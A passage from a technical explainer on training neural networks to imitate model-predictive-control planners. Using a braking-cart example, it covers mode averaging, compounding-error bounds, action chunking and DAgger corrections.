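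Real copied policies have similar gaps. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (Bemporad, 2026) reports a copied MPC policy with a mean squared error of 0.00062 and a worst error of 0.399, about 16 times the root-mean-square error. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), the network's mean errors were below 0.1%, yet about 2% of 35,000 test trajectories failed the validation check. A policy trained to copy a quadcopter's planner satisfied the planner's constraints in only 84.8% of runs.

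Engineers often train the network first and check afterwards that its error stays below some bound, as *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) describes. Bemporad trains on the worst error directly. If $\varepsilon_k$ is the student's error in the $k$-th training state, the loss is

$$
\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \sum_{k} \left( e^{\gamma \varepsilon_k} + e^{-\gamma \varepsilon_k} \right) ,
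$$

which approaches the largest $|\varepsilon_k|$ as $\gamma$ grows. Unlike the maximum itself, it is smooth, so fast optimisers can handle it. After each round of training, a search over the whole range of states looks for the one where the student and the planner differ most. The planner's action there joins the training set, and training starts again.

The resulting bound helps only if there is enough slack to absorb the error. If the student's braking is never off by more than 0.04 m/s², a cart that starts braking at 26 m will still stop in time, but one that starts at 25 m may not. The formula also treats positive and negative errors alike, so it doesn't push the student toward safer errors.

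The proof that a finite search comes close to the true worst error also requires the planner's action to change at a limited rate from state to state. If the action jumps from no braking to full braking, a student whose action changes continuously must be off by at least 1 m/s² somewhere near the jump. For the cart, this error is harmless if the student brakes early.

### Steering between two good options

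A jump is more dangerous when both sides of it are safe and the middle is not. Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead, and the planner can steer around it to the right ($u = 1$) or to the left ($u = -1$). If half the recordings go each way, a student that outputs $u$ has an average squared error of

$$
\tfrac12 (u-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (u+1)^2 = u^2 + 1 .
$$

The minimum is at $u = 0$, which takes the vehicle straight into the obstacle. If 70% of the recordings go right, the minimum moves to $u = 0.4$, and the vehicle may still hit the obstacle. Researchers call each separate group of good actions a "mode" and call this failure "mode averaging".

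A planner can produce both answers in the same state because its optimiser may converge to a different locally best plan depending on its initial guess. A planner that always gives the same answer in a given state can also be hard to copy safely. If it goes left whenever the vehicle is left of centre and right otherwise, a student whose steering varies continuously with the state has to steer somewhere in between when the vehicle is close to the centre.

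Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested this on four simulated navigation tasks. The student trained by regression followed the invalid average path in all four and never succeeded. It also failed every time on a real surgical robot, in a task with two valid ways to grasp tissue.

Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC*, found a similar gap when they copied an MPC planner for a seven-joint robot arm. In simulation, a student trained on squared error reached its target in 10% of runs, against 93% for the planner and about 96% for a diffusion policy. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action in several steps, so different noise can lead to different modes. The diffusion policy did better than the planner partly because the researchers had removed the planner's failed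 solutions from the training data.

If a diffusion policy's output changes gradually with the noise, some noise values must produce actions between the modes. Datres and colleagues prove a version of this claim, and their experiments with a flow matching policy, which is closely related, showed the same effect. The policy succeeded in 100% and 99% of runs on tasks with two and four modes, but in only 47% and 41% on two tasks with sixteen, although it covered all or nearly all of the modes. Training methods that force a network to be smooth make the problem worse.

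The policy also has to keep the same choice from one step to the next. If it draws fresh noise at every step, it may go left, then right, then left again. Marquez Julbe and colleagues considered their basic diffusion policy too jerky to run on the real arm, and fixed this by steering each new sample towards the previous one. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a basic diffusion policy for city driving that could represent the choice between left and right but was sometimes inconsistent.

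A diffusion policy with the right modes still copies the planner only approximately. Marquez Julbe and colleagues put a ball-shaped obstacle with a 20 cm radius in the simulated arm's way. Under the planner, the arm never went more than 2 mm into the obstacle. The diffusion policy stayed within that tolerance in 88.5% of runs and the regression student in 80.3%. Drawing 100 candidate action sequences and picking one predicted not to collide raised the diffusion policy's figure to 95.1%.

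Mode averaging may be rarer than the popularity of diffusion policies suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with flow matching on 28 common robotics benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision. Replacing its random action with the average of 64 samples barely lowered its success, for example from 97% to 95% on a pushing task, so its actions had no distinct modes. Datres and colleagues estimate that five standard simulated benchmarks contain only about 1.0 to 1.2 modes per state. These benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about a planner that sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right.

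A safe student doesn't need to reproduce both sides. One of the policies on the tissue-grasping task settled on a single grasp and succeeded in 85% of runs. An engineer who controls the planner can bias it toward one side, or give the better solution more weight in training. De Baecke and colleagues give more weight to recordings that reach the goal sooner than neighbouring ones, and failures rose without this weighting. The weighting doesn't favour either of two equally fast routes.

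### What clipping can and cannot fix

Clipping the output to the permitted range changes 2.04 m/s² to 2 m/s², so the student that braked too hard now matches the planner and stops exactly at the wall. Clipping does not change 1.96 m/s², because that value is already permitted.

An action limit is the same in every state, so a controller can enforce it using the output alone. But whether the cart can still stop after an action depends on its speed and its distance from the wall. To restrict the student to actions that keep the cart able to stop, the controller needs a model that predicts the next state and a control invariant set to test that state against. Karg and Lucia likewise note that clipping is enough to correct the network's output when the only constraints are upper and lower limits on the actions, but that state limits require an invariant set. *Safety Verification and Robustness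 Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) clips the output of a copied MPC policy and then has to verify separately that runs from a given set of starting states respect the state limits.

Ghezzi and colleagues' pole-balancing students had a form of clipping built in. Their last layer was a tanh function, which cannot produce a force beyond the limit, so they obeyed the action limit even in the runs where they broke a state limit. But a tanh layer approaches its maximum without ever reaching it. If the cart's student had such a layer scaled to 2 m/s², it would always brake slightly too softly on the braking curve, and every error there would be towards the wall.

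### How this differs from covariate shift

Covariate shift is a difference between the states seen in training and those encountered in use. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, distinguish a student's error on the expert's own states from its error when it acts for itself, which can be much larger. The first error alone is enough to make the soft braker crash. Its braking is off by a constant 0.04 m/s², and when it hits the wall it is only 0.38 m ahead of where the planner would have been and 0.18 m/s faster.

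Two of the experiments above also point to causes other than covariate shift. The navigation students in Datres and colleagues' tests saw a single image and output the whole path at once, so they could not drift into unfamiliar states before choosing. Ghezzi and colleagues collected training data while the student was partly or fully in control, so the data included states the student had reached, but the student still broke a limit in 22.5% of runs.

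An engineer can test for this failure by putting the student in states from the planner's recordings, letting it take one action, and checking whether the next state is still in the feasible set. If it isn't, recording more unfamiliar states won't fix the problem. This failure can also lead the student into unfamiliar states. A planner that always keeps the cart able to stop never visits a state from which it can't, so its recordings don't show what to do after the student first brakes too weakly.

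## How errors grow when the student reaches unfamiliar states

Once the soft braker leaves the recorded states, its next error may be larger than the first and can take the cart to an even less familiar state. How fast these errors can grow depends heavily on whether the student chooses from a short list of actions or outputs a number, such as an acceleration.

### Two sources of covariate shift

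Let $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ be the distribution of states in the recordings and $p_{\text{use}}(x)$ the distribution of states that the student meets when it is in control. Covariate shift means that

$$
p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x), \quad \text{while } \pi^*(x) \text{ stays the same for every } x .
$$

The student visits states in different proportions than in training and may reach some it never saw there, although the right action in each state is the same.

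The student's own errors can lead it to states unlike those it was trained on. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that ordinary supervised learning assumes training and test examples come from the same distribution, but a learned policy influences its own later inputs. Braking late changes the student's next state, whereas mislabeling a photograph doesn't change which photograph a classifier receives next.

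A changed environment can also put the student in unfamiliar states. Suppose every recorded run starts at 4 m/s, and then somebody releases the cart at 3 m/s with 5 m left. Even a student that had never made an error would be in an unfamiliar state. Engineers can tell whether the cause is the environment or the student's errors by running the planner under the present conditions. If its runs still look like the old recordings, the student's errors are the cause.

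The wet track is a bigger change than covariate shift because it changes the right action in some states. For example, at 4 m/s and 6 m from the line, the cart should now be braking. The results below assume that the machine, its starting states and the planner stay as they were in training, so they cover only the shift that the student causes.

### From one mistake to many

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a student that learned to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a person driving. A linear formula could predict the person's steering almost as accurately on held-out recordings as on the training data. Yet the car failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra data of the same kind fixed this.

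Ross and Bagnell's bound shows how a low error rate can lead to such a result. Suppose the actions come from a finite list, the planner is deterministic, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the student would choose a different action from the planner at step $t$ of a run the planner controls. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over a run of $T$ steps.

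Now compare a run under the planner with a run under the student, with the same starting state and the same random disturbances. The two runs are identical until the student first chooses a different action. The probability that it has done so by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, which is at most $\varepsilon T$. In the worst case, every step from then on costs 1 where the planner would have paid nothing. Adding up the steps gives

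$$
\text{expected excess cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon T \;=\; \varepsilon T^2 .
$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the student can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake may affect. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the excess would be at most $\varepsilon T$.

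No tighter bound holds without further assumptions. Suppose the cart runs along a ridge and can't get back up once it falls off. If the student has a 10% chance of falling at the first of 100 steps and otherwise copies perfectly, its average error rate is $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Its expected excess cost is 10% of 100 steps, or 10, which equals $\varepsilon T^2$.

### The same argument for a constraint

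If the planner never breaks a constraint, the student can break it only after choosing a different action from the planner's. The probability that the student ever breaks the constraint is therefore at most $\varepsilon T$, but the expected number of steps it spends in violation can reach $\varepsilon T^2$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the student breaks the constraint in at most 10% of runs and violates it for at most 10 steps per run on average. The table compares these bounds with the corresponding values for the ridge when the student has the same 0.1% chance of falling off at every step.

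| Steps in a run | Chance of falling off | Bound $\varepsilon T$ | Expected steps off the ridge | Bound $\varepsilon T^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 20% | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100% | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps nearly doubles the chance of a fall and nearly quadruples the number of steps spent off the ridge. The chance of any violation matters most when the constraint is to avoid hitting a wall, but the number of steps in violation matters more for a reactor that is damaged slightly by every minute above its maximum temperature.

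Both bounds are often pessimistic, because most disagreements with the planner are harmless. A student that brakes for a moment 60 m from the wall has made a mistake by this definition but is in no danger. Many machines also recover from mistakes. Bagnell notes that one can replace $T$ by an effective horizon, the number of steps over which a single mistake has consequences. If that horizon is five steps, the expected number of violating steps at $T = 100$ is at most about 0.5 instead of 10, but the bound on the chance of any violation stays at 10%, since recovering doesn't undo a collision. DAgger's bound improves on $\varepsilon T^2$ when recovery is possible.

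### Log loss and the length of the run

The factor of $T$ in these bounds comes partly from measuring error one decision at a time. A student that is wrong at every step in one run out of 1,000, and makes no mistakes in the others, has $\varepsilon = 0.001$. For runs of 100 steps, the bound on the chance of a violation is 10%, but only 0.1% of the student's runs contain any mistake.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, avoid this loss by analysing whole runs. Their student outputs a probability for each action, and they train it on log loss, which is $\log(1/p)$ when the student gave probability $p$ to the planner's actual choice. Their results imply that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the recordings,

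$$
\Pr(\text{any mistake in a run}) \;\le\; \frac{8 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} ,
$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded runs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the training procedure can choose from. The length of the run does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs and $\delta = 1\%$, the chance of any mistake, and so of any violation, is at most 1.5%.

The argument is simpler when the candidates are deterministic. Suppose one of them would make a mistake in 5% of runs. The chance that it matches the planner throughout 200 recorded runs is $0.95^{200}$, or about one in 28,500, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. With enough runs, training rules out nearly all such candidates.

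The result holds under three conditions. The candidate policies must include the planner's own policy. The student must use the same network at every step, because with a separate network for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$. The planner must be deterministic, which excludes an optimiser that starts from random guesses and sometimes returns a different plan. For random experts, the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Foster and colleagues prove that, under the three conditions, even a student that can query the expert during training cannot in general do better.

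They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game *Beam Rider*, with runs of different lengths. The gap between student and expert, adjusted for run length, did not grow with longer runs in either case.

### Continuous actions almost never match

A student that outputs a number almost never outputs exactly the planner's number. The soft braker's 1.96 m/s² counts as a mistake, and so would 1.9999. If every action is a mistake, then $\varepsilon = 1$ and the bound on the chance of a violation is at least 100%, so neither argument gives a guarantee.

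More data can reduce a learner's error without making an exact match more likely. Simchowitz and colleagues consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than 1. A learner that sees such a function's exact value at $n$ random points can reduce its typical error to about $1/n$. But it can't determine the exact values between those points, so the probability of a mismatch at a new point is 1 for every $n$.

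Some planners avoid this problem because they use only a few actions. The cart planner that minimises travel time either holds speed or brakes fully, so a student that chooses between those two can match it exactly. For other planners, engineers can round the actions to a grid, but rounding adds its own error. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 m/s² turns 1.74 into 1.7, an error as large as the one that made the soft braker hit the wall. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that a learner restricted to rounded data cannot, in general, do better than a total error proportional to $T$ times the sum of two terms, one from having finitely many recordings and one from rounding. Collecting more recordings shrinks only the first. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can instead grow exponentially with $T$.

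### Exponential growth in a stable system

Exponential growth would be no surprise in a machine that is hard to balance, such as a pole standing on a cart. Simchowitz and colleagues show that it can also occur in machines that correct disturbances by themselves. They use a strong definition of stability. For any two runs, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$, it requires

$$
\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\| ,
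$$

with $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Any difference between the runs, whether in the starting state or in an action, fades by a factor of $\rho$ per step. A heated room behaves this way: ten minutes of extra heating makes it warmer for a while, and then the difference disappears. The cart does not, because without friction a brief extra push changes its speed for good.

A machine is open-loop stable if this holds when the actions are fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable under a policy if this holds when the policy sets the actions based on the state and the $u_t$ are disturbances added to those actions.

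Errors do not compound if the machine is closed-loop stable under the student. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the excess cost is then at most $C(2+L)/(1-\rho)$ times the student's total error on the planner's states, where $L$ limits how sharply the student's action changes with the state. For $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 1$, this factor is 30, regardless of how long the run is. But a machine can be stable both on its own and under the planner, yet unstable under a student that closely copies the planner.

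Their main theorem describes a family of such problems. The machine is open-loop stable, closed-loop stable under the expert, and smooth, and so is the expert. From $n$ recorded runs, a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to some small $\epsilon_n$. But whatever algorithm trains it, a student that is smooth and "simple" (in a sense explained below) has, on at least one machine in the family, an excess cost of at least

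$$
c \cdot \min\left\{ 1.05^{T} \epsilon_n , \; \frac{1}{M L^2} \right\} ,
$$

where $c$ is a constant and $M$ limits the curvature of the student's policy. Over 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130. If the training error falls with the square root of the number of runs, offsetting 100 extra steps takes about 17,000 times as many runs. The growth stops at a cap that depends on the student's smoothness. A companion result shows that the large errors are not confined to rare runs but occur with at least some fixed probability.

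### Two machines with the same recordings

The proof rests on two machines that produce identical recordings but need different corrections. Each has a state with two parts, $y$ and $z$, and two actions, $u_y$ and $u_z$. With the value that Simchowitz and colleagues use for their free parameter, the machines are:

- Machine 1: $y' = 1.25y + 0.375z + u_y$ and $z' = -0.375y + 0.5z + u_z$
- Machine 2: $y' = -0.9375y + 0.375z + u_y$ and $z' = 0.5z + u_z$

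Each machine has its own expert, which brings $y$ to zero in one step and halves $z$. On machine 1, the expert applies $u_y = -1.25y - 0.375z$ and $u_z = 0.375y$. On machine 2, it applies $u_y = 0.9375y - 0.375z$ and $u_z = 0$.

If every recorded run starts with $y = 0$, then $y$ stays at zero, and the recordings from both machines show $u_y = -0.375z$, $u_z = 0$ and $z$ halving at each step. The recordings therefore don't show which machine produced them or how the expert would respond to a nonzero $y$.

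A smooth student that matches the recordings must behave near the origin like $u_y = ay - 0.375z$, where the data do not determine the number $a$. Substituting this into the equations gives $y' = (1.25 + a)\,y$ on machine 1 and $y' = (a - 0.9375)\,y$ on machine 2. For $y$ to shrink, $a$ must lie between −2.25 and −0.25 on machine 1, and between −0.0625 and 1.9375 on machine 2. These ranges do not overlap, so no value of $a$ works on both machines. With the best compromise, $a \approx -0.156$, $y$ grows by about 9.4% per step on either machine, and an initial deviation of 0.001 reaches 0.088 after 50 steps.

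With no control, deviations on both machines would eventually die away. On machine 1, a deviation in $y$ would first grow to about 1.6 times its original size, return to that size after 15 steps and then die away, because a positive $y$ pushes $z$ down and a negative $z$ pulls $y$ back. The copied term $-0.375z$ cancels that pull. The expert can safely cancel it because it also corrects $y$ directly, but that correction never appears in the recordings.

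The full construction pushes $y$ away from zero by starting half of the runs in a separate region, where the expert's first action follows a complicated function that the student can only estimate. The estimation error moves $y$ slightly off zero, and the instability then makes this deviation grow.

The recordings lack the small deviations that the student itself produces. This resembles the earlier argument about two planners, only one of which had a wall, whose identical recordings lacked the states in which the constraint mattered.

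### What the proof assumes

The learner in the theorem is not given the machine's dynamics. If it were, it could limit its search to students that stabilise the machine, and errors would not compound exponentially, although finding such a student may be slow. On machine 1, for example, any student with $a$ between −2.25 and −0.25 stabilises the machine.

Engineers who copy their own planner have more information than this learner, because the planner contains a model of the machine. They can also compute the planner's action at a state where $y$ is not zero, or record how its action changes with the state, as Taylor Series Imitation Learning does. But plain behavior cloning uses none of this information, so a good model does not protect an engineer who trains the student that way.

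The theorem also covers only simple students. A student is simple if its average action is a smooth function of the current state and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. An ordinary network trained on squared error fits this description if its activation functions are smooth. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the ways out with a machine that has one state variable, $x' = \pm 1.1x + u$, where the student doesn't know the sign. (They allow any factor above 1.) A smooth student fails for one of the two signs. These students do not:

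- One alternates between $u = -1.1x$ and $u = 1.1x$. If the first action has the wrong sign, it multiplies the error by 2.2, and the second action then brings it to zero.
- Another chooses between the same two actions at random. Each step either removes the error or multiplies it by 2.2.
- A third chooses between them according to the size of $x$, with a rule that switches ever more rapidly near zero, so it isn't smooth.

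The alternating student keeps a constraint more reliably than the random student. Suppose the error starts at 0.001 and the limit is 1. The alternating student's error never exceeds 0.0022. The random student crosses the limit if it chooses wrongly nine times in a row, which happens in one run out of 512. So a deviation that is small on average can still occasionally break the constraint.

No such trick works in general for machines that may be unstable on their own. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows as $2^T$, up to a cap, for every method that learns from the expert's runs alone, even if the student uses memory and randomness. The bound holds only for machines with enough state variables, but the required number grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

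### Acting without looking

Two common robotics techniques produce students that are not simple. Diffusion policies have randomness that depends on the state. Action chunking trains the student to output several actions at once and carry them out before observing the state again, so its action is not a function of the current state.

Simchowitz and colleagues compared several policies on the kind of machine used in their proof. They measured the largest deviation in a variable that the expert keeps at zero, which is also how one would check a limit on that variable. The errors of the student trained on squared error compounded badly, and its deviations in use grew during training even as its error on held-out recordings fell. A diffusion policy deviated less, and diffusion policies that executed actions in chunks of four or eight deviated less still, without exponential growth. Purely random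 actions caused larger deviations than the learned policies at first, but eventually smaller ones, because the machine kept correcting them.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of the chunking result in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The theorem assumes that the machine is open-loop stable and that the student's chunks are what some stable combination of policy and machine model would produce. If the chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation from the expert's run is at most a constant times the training error, however long the run. The student cannot react badly to its own errors while executing a chunk, and the effects of those errors have time to die out. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants in the stability condition. Chunk length here means the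 number of actions the student executes before observing the state again, so predicting ten actions and executing one gives no such guarantee.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, argue that observing the state less often is not essential to the benefit of action chunking. In their model, an error in the state carries over in full to the next step, and the student's reaction can add as much again, so the error can double at every step and reach the order of $2^T\varepsilon$. With chunks of $k$ actions, the student reacts to an error $e$ with up to $k$ actions that are each wrong by $e$, so the error grows by a factor of at most $k+1$ per chunk, or $(k+1)^{T/k}$ over the run. For $T = 100$, this bound is about $10^{30}$ without chunking, $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ with chunks of 10, and 2,601 with chunks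 of 50.

Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for a delayed student, which chooses a new action at every step based on the observation from $k$ steps earlier. Earlier states contain less accumulated error and look more like the training data. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks from the Libero benchmark, students that acted on the current observation succeeded in 68.9% of runs, chunked students in 89.2% and delayed students in 94.0%. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the success rates were 28.0%, 75.2% and 51.6%, so delay accounted for only part of chunking's benefit on that task. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an averaging effect, since a chunked student learns to predict each action from several earlier observations.

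The experts in these tests were people, and part of the advantage came from human habits such as pausing before pulling a drawer. A planner that always gives the same action in the same state lacks these habits, so chunking or delay should bring less benefit to a student that copies it.

Both techniques also make the student slower to react to anything unexpected. At ten decisions per second, a cart moving at 4 m/s covers 3.2 m during a chunk of eight actions. If the cart needed to start braking early in that chunk but the chunk's actions keep its speed constant, it can no longer stop in time.

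### Do real tasks absorb errors?

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues say that chunking is "not a silver bullet" because it depends on open-loop stability. They note that many robot arms are close to open-loop stable when the student commands positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the condition on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. From a given state, the test adds a small error to one action and measures how the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs changes. The remaining actions either play out unchanged or come from the policy, which observes the new state at every step. Goyal fits an exponential rate to the gap and calls a state stable or unstable only if the rate is large enough and clear enough to trust.

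In most states, errors neither clearly grew nor clearly shrank, but in the rest they grew more often than they shrank. For recorded human demonstrations, the median growth was about 0.9% per step on a task with a can and 1.7% on one with a square nut, or about 24% and 50% over the 24 steps measured. Much of this came early, so extrapolating from a short window would overstate the growth. Letting the policy observe and react rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage.

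These rates are far below the doubling per step in the worst-case theorems, but they give little support to the assumption that the machine will damp out the student's errors between observations. Even if an error doesn't grow, it adds to the next one as long as it persists.

### Recordings that spread out

Ordinary behavior cloning can avoid exponential growth if the recordings contain deviations in every direction. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for a smooth expert that stabilises the machine, even if the machine is unstable by itself. At each step, the expert's states must have a probability density that changes gradually over some convex region, and they must rarely come near the region's edge. If the training error is also small enough, the excess cost grows at most in proportion to $T$. For the two machines above, recordings that began at many different values of $y$ would have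 contained the correction that the student needs.

Planners with constraints often produce the opposite kind of data. The cart planner that minimises travel time brings every run onto the same braking curve, $v^2 = 4d$, however widely the starting states vary. Where the wall constraint is active, its recordings form a thin line with no data on either side. Such a planner isn't smooth either, because its action jumps when braking starts.

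Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions in some of the recorded runs. The machine carries out the noisy action, but the recording keeps the action the expert intended, so the student learns how the expert corrects small deviations. They prove that this keeps the student's errors from growing exponentially, even on unstable machines, if the machine and the expert are smooth and the noise is suitably small. In tests with a simulated running robot, sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. The other runs must stay free of noise because noise shifts the average path, and a student trained only on noisy runs would learn the original path less accurately.

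This method has a problem when the cart is on its braking curve, because any noise that weakens the braking leaves the cart unable to stop in time. A planner with a hard constraint then finds no legal plan, so there is no action to record. Noise can produce examples of recovery only if the planner leaves enough margin to recover.

### From costs to a yes-or-no limit

Simchowitz and colleagues state their results for Lipschitz costs, which here means that moving the state by some distance changes the cost of a step by no more than that distance. A constraint doesn't have this property, because a very small movement can break it. With distance in metres, the cost of stopping 1 cm past the line is at most 0.02 higher than the cost of stopping 1 cm before it, but only the cart that stops past the line breaks the constraint.

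The lower bound still applies to some constraints. In the proof, the cost of a run is the largest cost reached at any step, and it is zero whenever the expert is in control. The expert therefore always obeys a constraint that this cost must never exceed some level $b$. If $b$ is below the cap in the theorem, a simple student breaks the constraint on at least one machine in the family, with at least some fixed probability, once the run is long enough. The argument may not apply to a limit that lies far from the expert's path.

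The positive results do not carry over so easily, because a small average deviation is no guarantee against crossing a limit. If the planner stops exactly at the line, a deviation of a millimetre in the wrong direction is enough. If the planner always keeps a distance $m$ from the limit, the student has to deviate by more than $m$ to break it. Let $J$ be the expected total squared deviation over a run, the quantity that Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues bound (with each step's contribution capped at 1). For $m$ up to 1, Markov's inequality then gives

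$$
\Pr(\text{the student ever breaks the limit}) \;\le\; \frac{J}{m^2} .
$$

With $J = 0.0001$, a margin of 0.1 limits the probability to 1% and a margin of 0.5 limits it to 0.04%, but with no margin there is no bound.

How fast errors grow determines how long a given margin lasts. If the total deviation stays bounded, as in the chunking theorem, the same margin works for runs of any length. But a deviation that grows by 5% per step grows tenfold about every 47 steps, and the margin would have to grow with it.

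## Asking the planner to correct the student

Behavior cloning never teaches the student how to recover from its own mistakes, because the planner doesn't make them. But an engineer can take any state the student has reached and compute what the planner would do there. The best-known method built on this idea is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

### How DAgger works

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the method. With a planner as the expert, the steps are:

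1. Record runs with the planner in control and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student control the machine and record the states it reaches.
3. Compute the planner's action in each of those states, without carrying it out.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new student on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the student that does best in a validation test.

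In the early rounds, the planner can choose some of the actions, with a probability that falls towards zero. Otherwise, a poor first student may fill the data with states that a better student would never visit.

In one of the original experiments, the expert was a planner that played the video game *Super Mario Bros.* It could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, while the student had only features of recent screen images. Students trained on the planner's own runs often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed the character right next to one, and more recordings didn't help. With DAgger, when students got stuck during training, the planner supplied actions that would free them, and later students learned those actions. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples, the character covered about 3,000 units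 per stage on average, out of roughly 4,250. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, the student stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

### What correction does to the bound

Suppose again that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the student's average error rate in runs that the student controls, instead of runs that the planner controls. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the planner takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that

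$$
\text{expected excess cost} \;\le\; u\,T\,\varepsilon .
$$

This follows from comparing a run in which the student hands over to the planner after $t$ steps with one in which it hands over after $t-1$. The two runs differ only in whether the student or the planner chooses the action at step $t$. If both would choose the same action, the costs are equal. Otherwise, the costs differ by at most $u$. Repeating the comparison for each $t$ from 1 to $T$ connects a run that the planner controls throughout to one that the student controls throughout, and the differences add up to at most $uT\varepsilon$.

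For example, suppose the planner can always bring an overheated reactor back below its limit within five steps. If each step above the limit counts as 1, then $u = 5$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and runs of 1,000 steps, the reactor spends at most 5 steps per run above the limit on average. Behavior cloning's bound of $\varepsilon T^2$ is 1,000 steps, which is the entire run.

DAgger still has to make $\varepsilon$ small. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the students has an error rate on its own states close to the lowest that any single policy in the family achieves on all the collected states. If two states look the same on the student's camera but need different actions, that lowest rate may be high, and more corrections won't reduce it. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't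 have. The bound counts any difference from the planner's action as a mistake, so it gives no useful guarantee for a student that outputs an acceleration, which will almost never match the planner's exactly.

### Why a planner is a convenient teacher

DAgger needs a large number of expert actions, and people are not good at supplying them. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that a person cannot steer well when the car doesn't respond, as in DAgger, where the student is usually driving. The work also tires people quickly. In their driving simulations, DAgger gathered up to 390,000 states per round.

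A planner needs only the current state to compute an action, and the action is equally good whether or not it is carried out. The engineer can therefore compute the planner's actions after the run has ended, so even a planner far too slow to control the machine can correct the student. The planner can also use information that the student will not have, as in the *Mario* experiment.

### Mistakes that the planner cannot undo

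The improvement from $\varepsilon T^2$ to $uT\varepsilon$ disappears when $u$ is of order $T$. Suppose the cart is moving at 4 m/s with exactly 4 m left, and the student holds its speed for another tenth of a second. Even if the planner then brakes fully, the cart stops 0.4 m past the line. If each step past the line has a cost of 1 and the cart cannot reverse, this one action adds 1 to the cost for every step from the crossing to the end of the run. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this worst case, but expect $u$ to be small when the expert can return within a few steps to the kind of states it would have visited anyway.

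It may make more sense to count a collision once, however long the cart stays past the line. Then $u$ is at most 1, and the chance of a collision is at most $\varepsilon T$ by the same bound. Behavior cloning has a bound of the same form, with $\varepsilon$ measured on the planner's states. DAgger may still prevent many collisions in practice, since it trains the student on states just before the last braking point, but this bound is not evidence that it will.

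### States in which there is no correction

Once the cart is outside the feasible set, a planner with a hard constraint returns no action, so step 3 of DAgger produces nothing.

This can leave very few corrections near the wall. For example, a student trained on recordings that end 60 m from the line may always hold its speed. If it drives on at 4 m/s and makes ten decisions a second, it will make decisions at 4.4 m, 4 m and 3.6 m from the line. The planner would still hold speed at 4.4 m and brake fully at 4 m, but it has no legal plan at 3.6 m. Each run therefore adds only one example of braking. That example is valuable because it distinguishes this planner from one with no wall, but the next student has to brake almost perfectly at 4 m to reach a second state where the planner can correct it.

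Ahn and colleagues fill such gaps with the planner's action at the nearest permitted state. This works if the machine has gone slightly past a limit and the nearest permitted state has a legal plan. It doesn't help the cart at 3.6 m, which hasn't crossed the line yet. The nearest permitted state is the cart's own state, and the planner can't find a legal plan from there.

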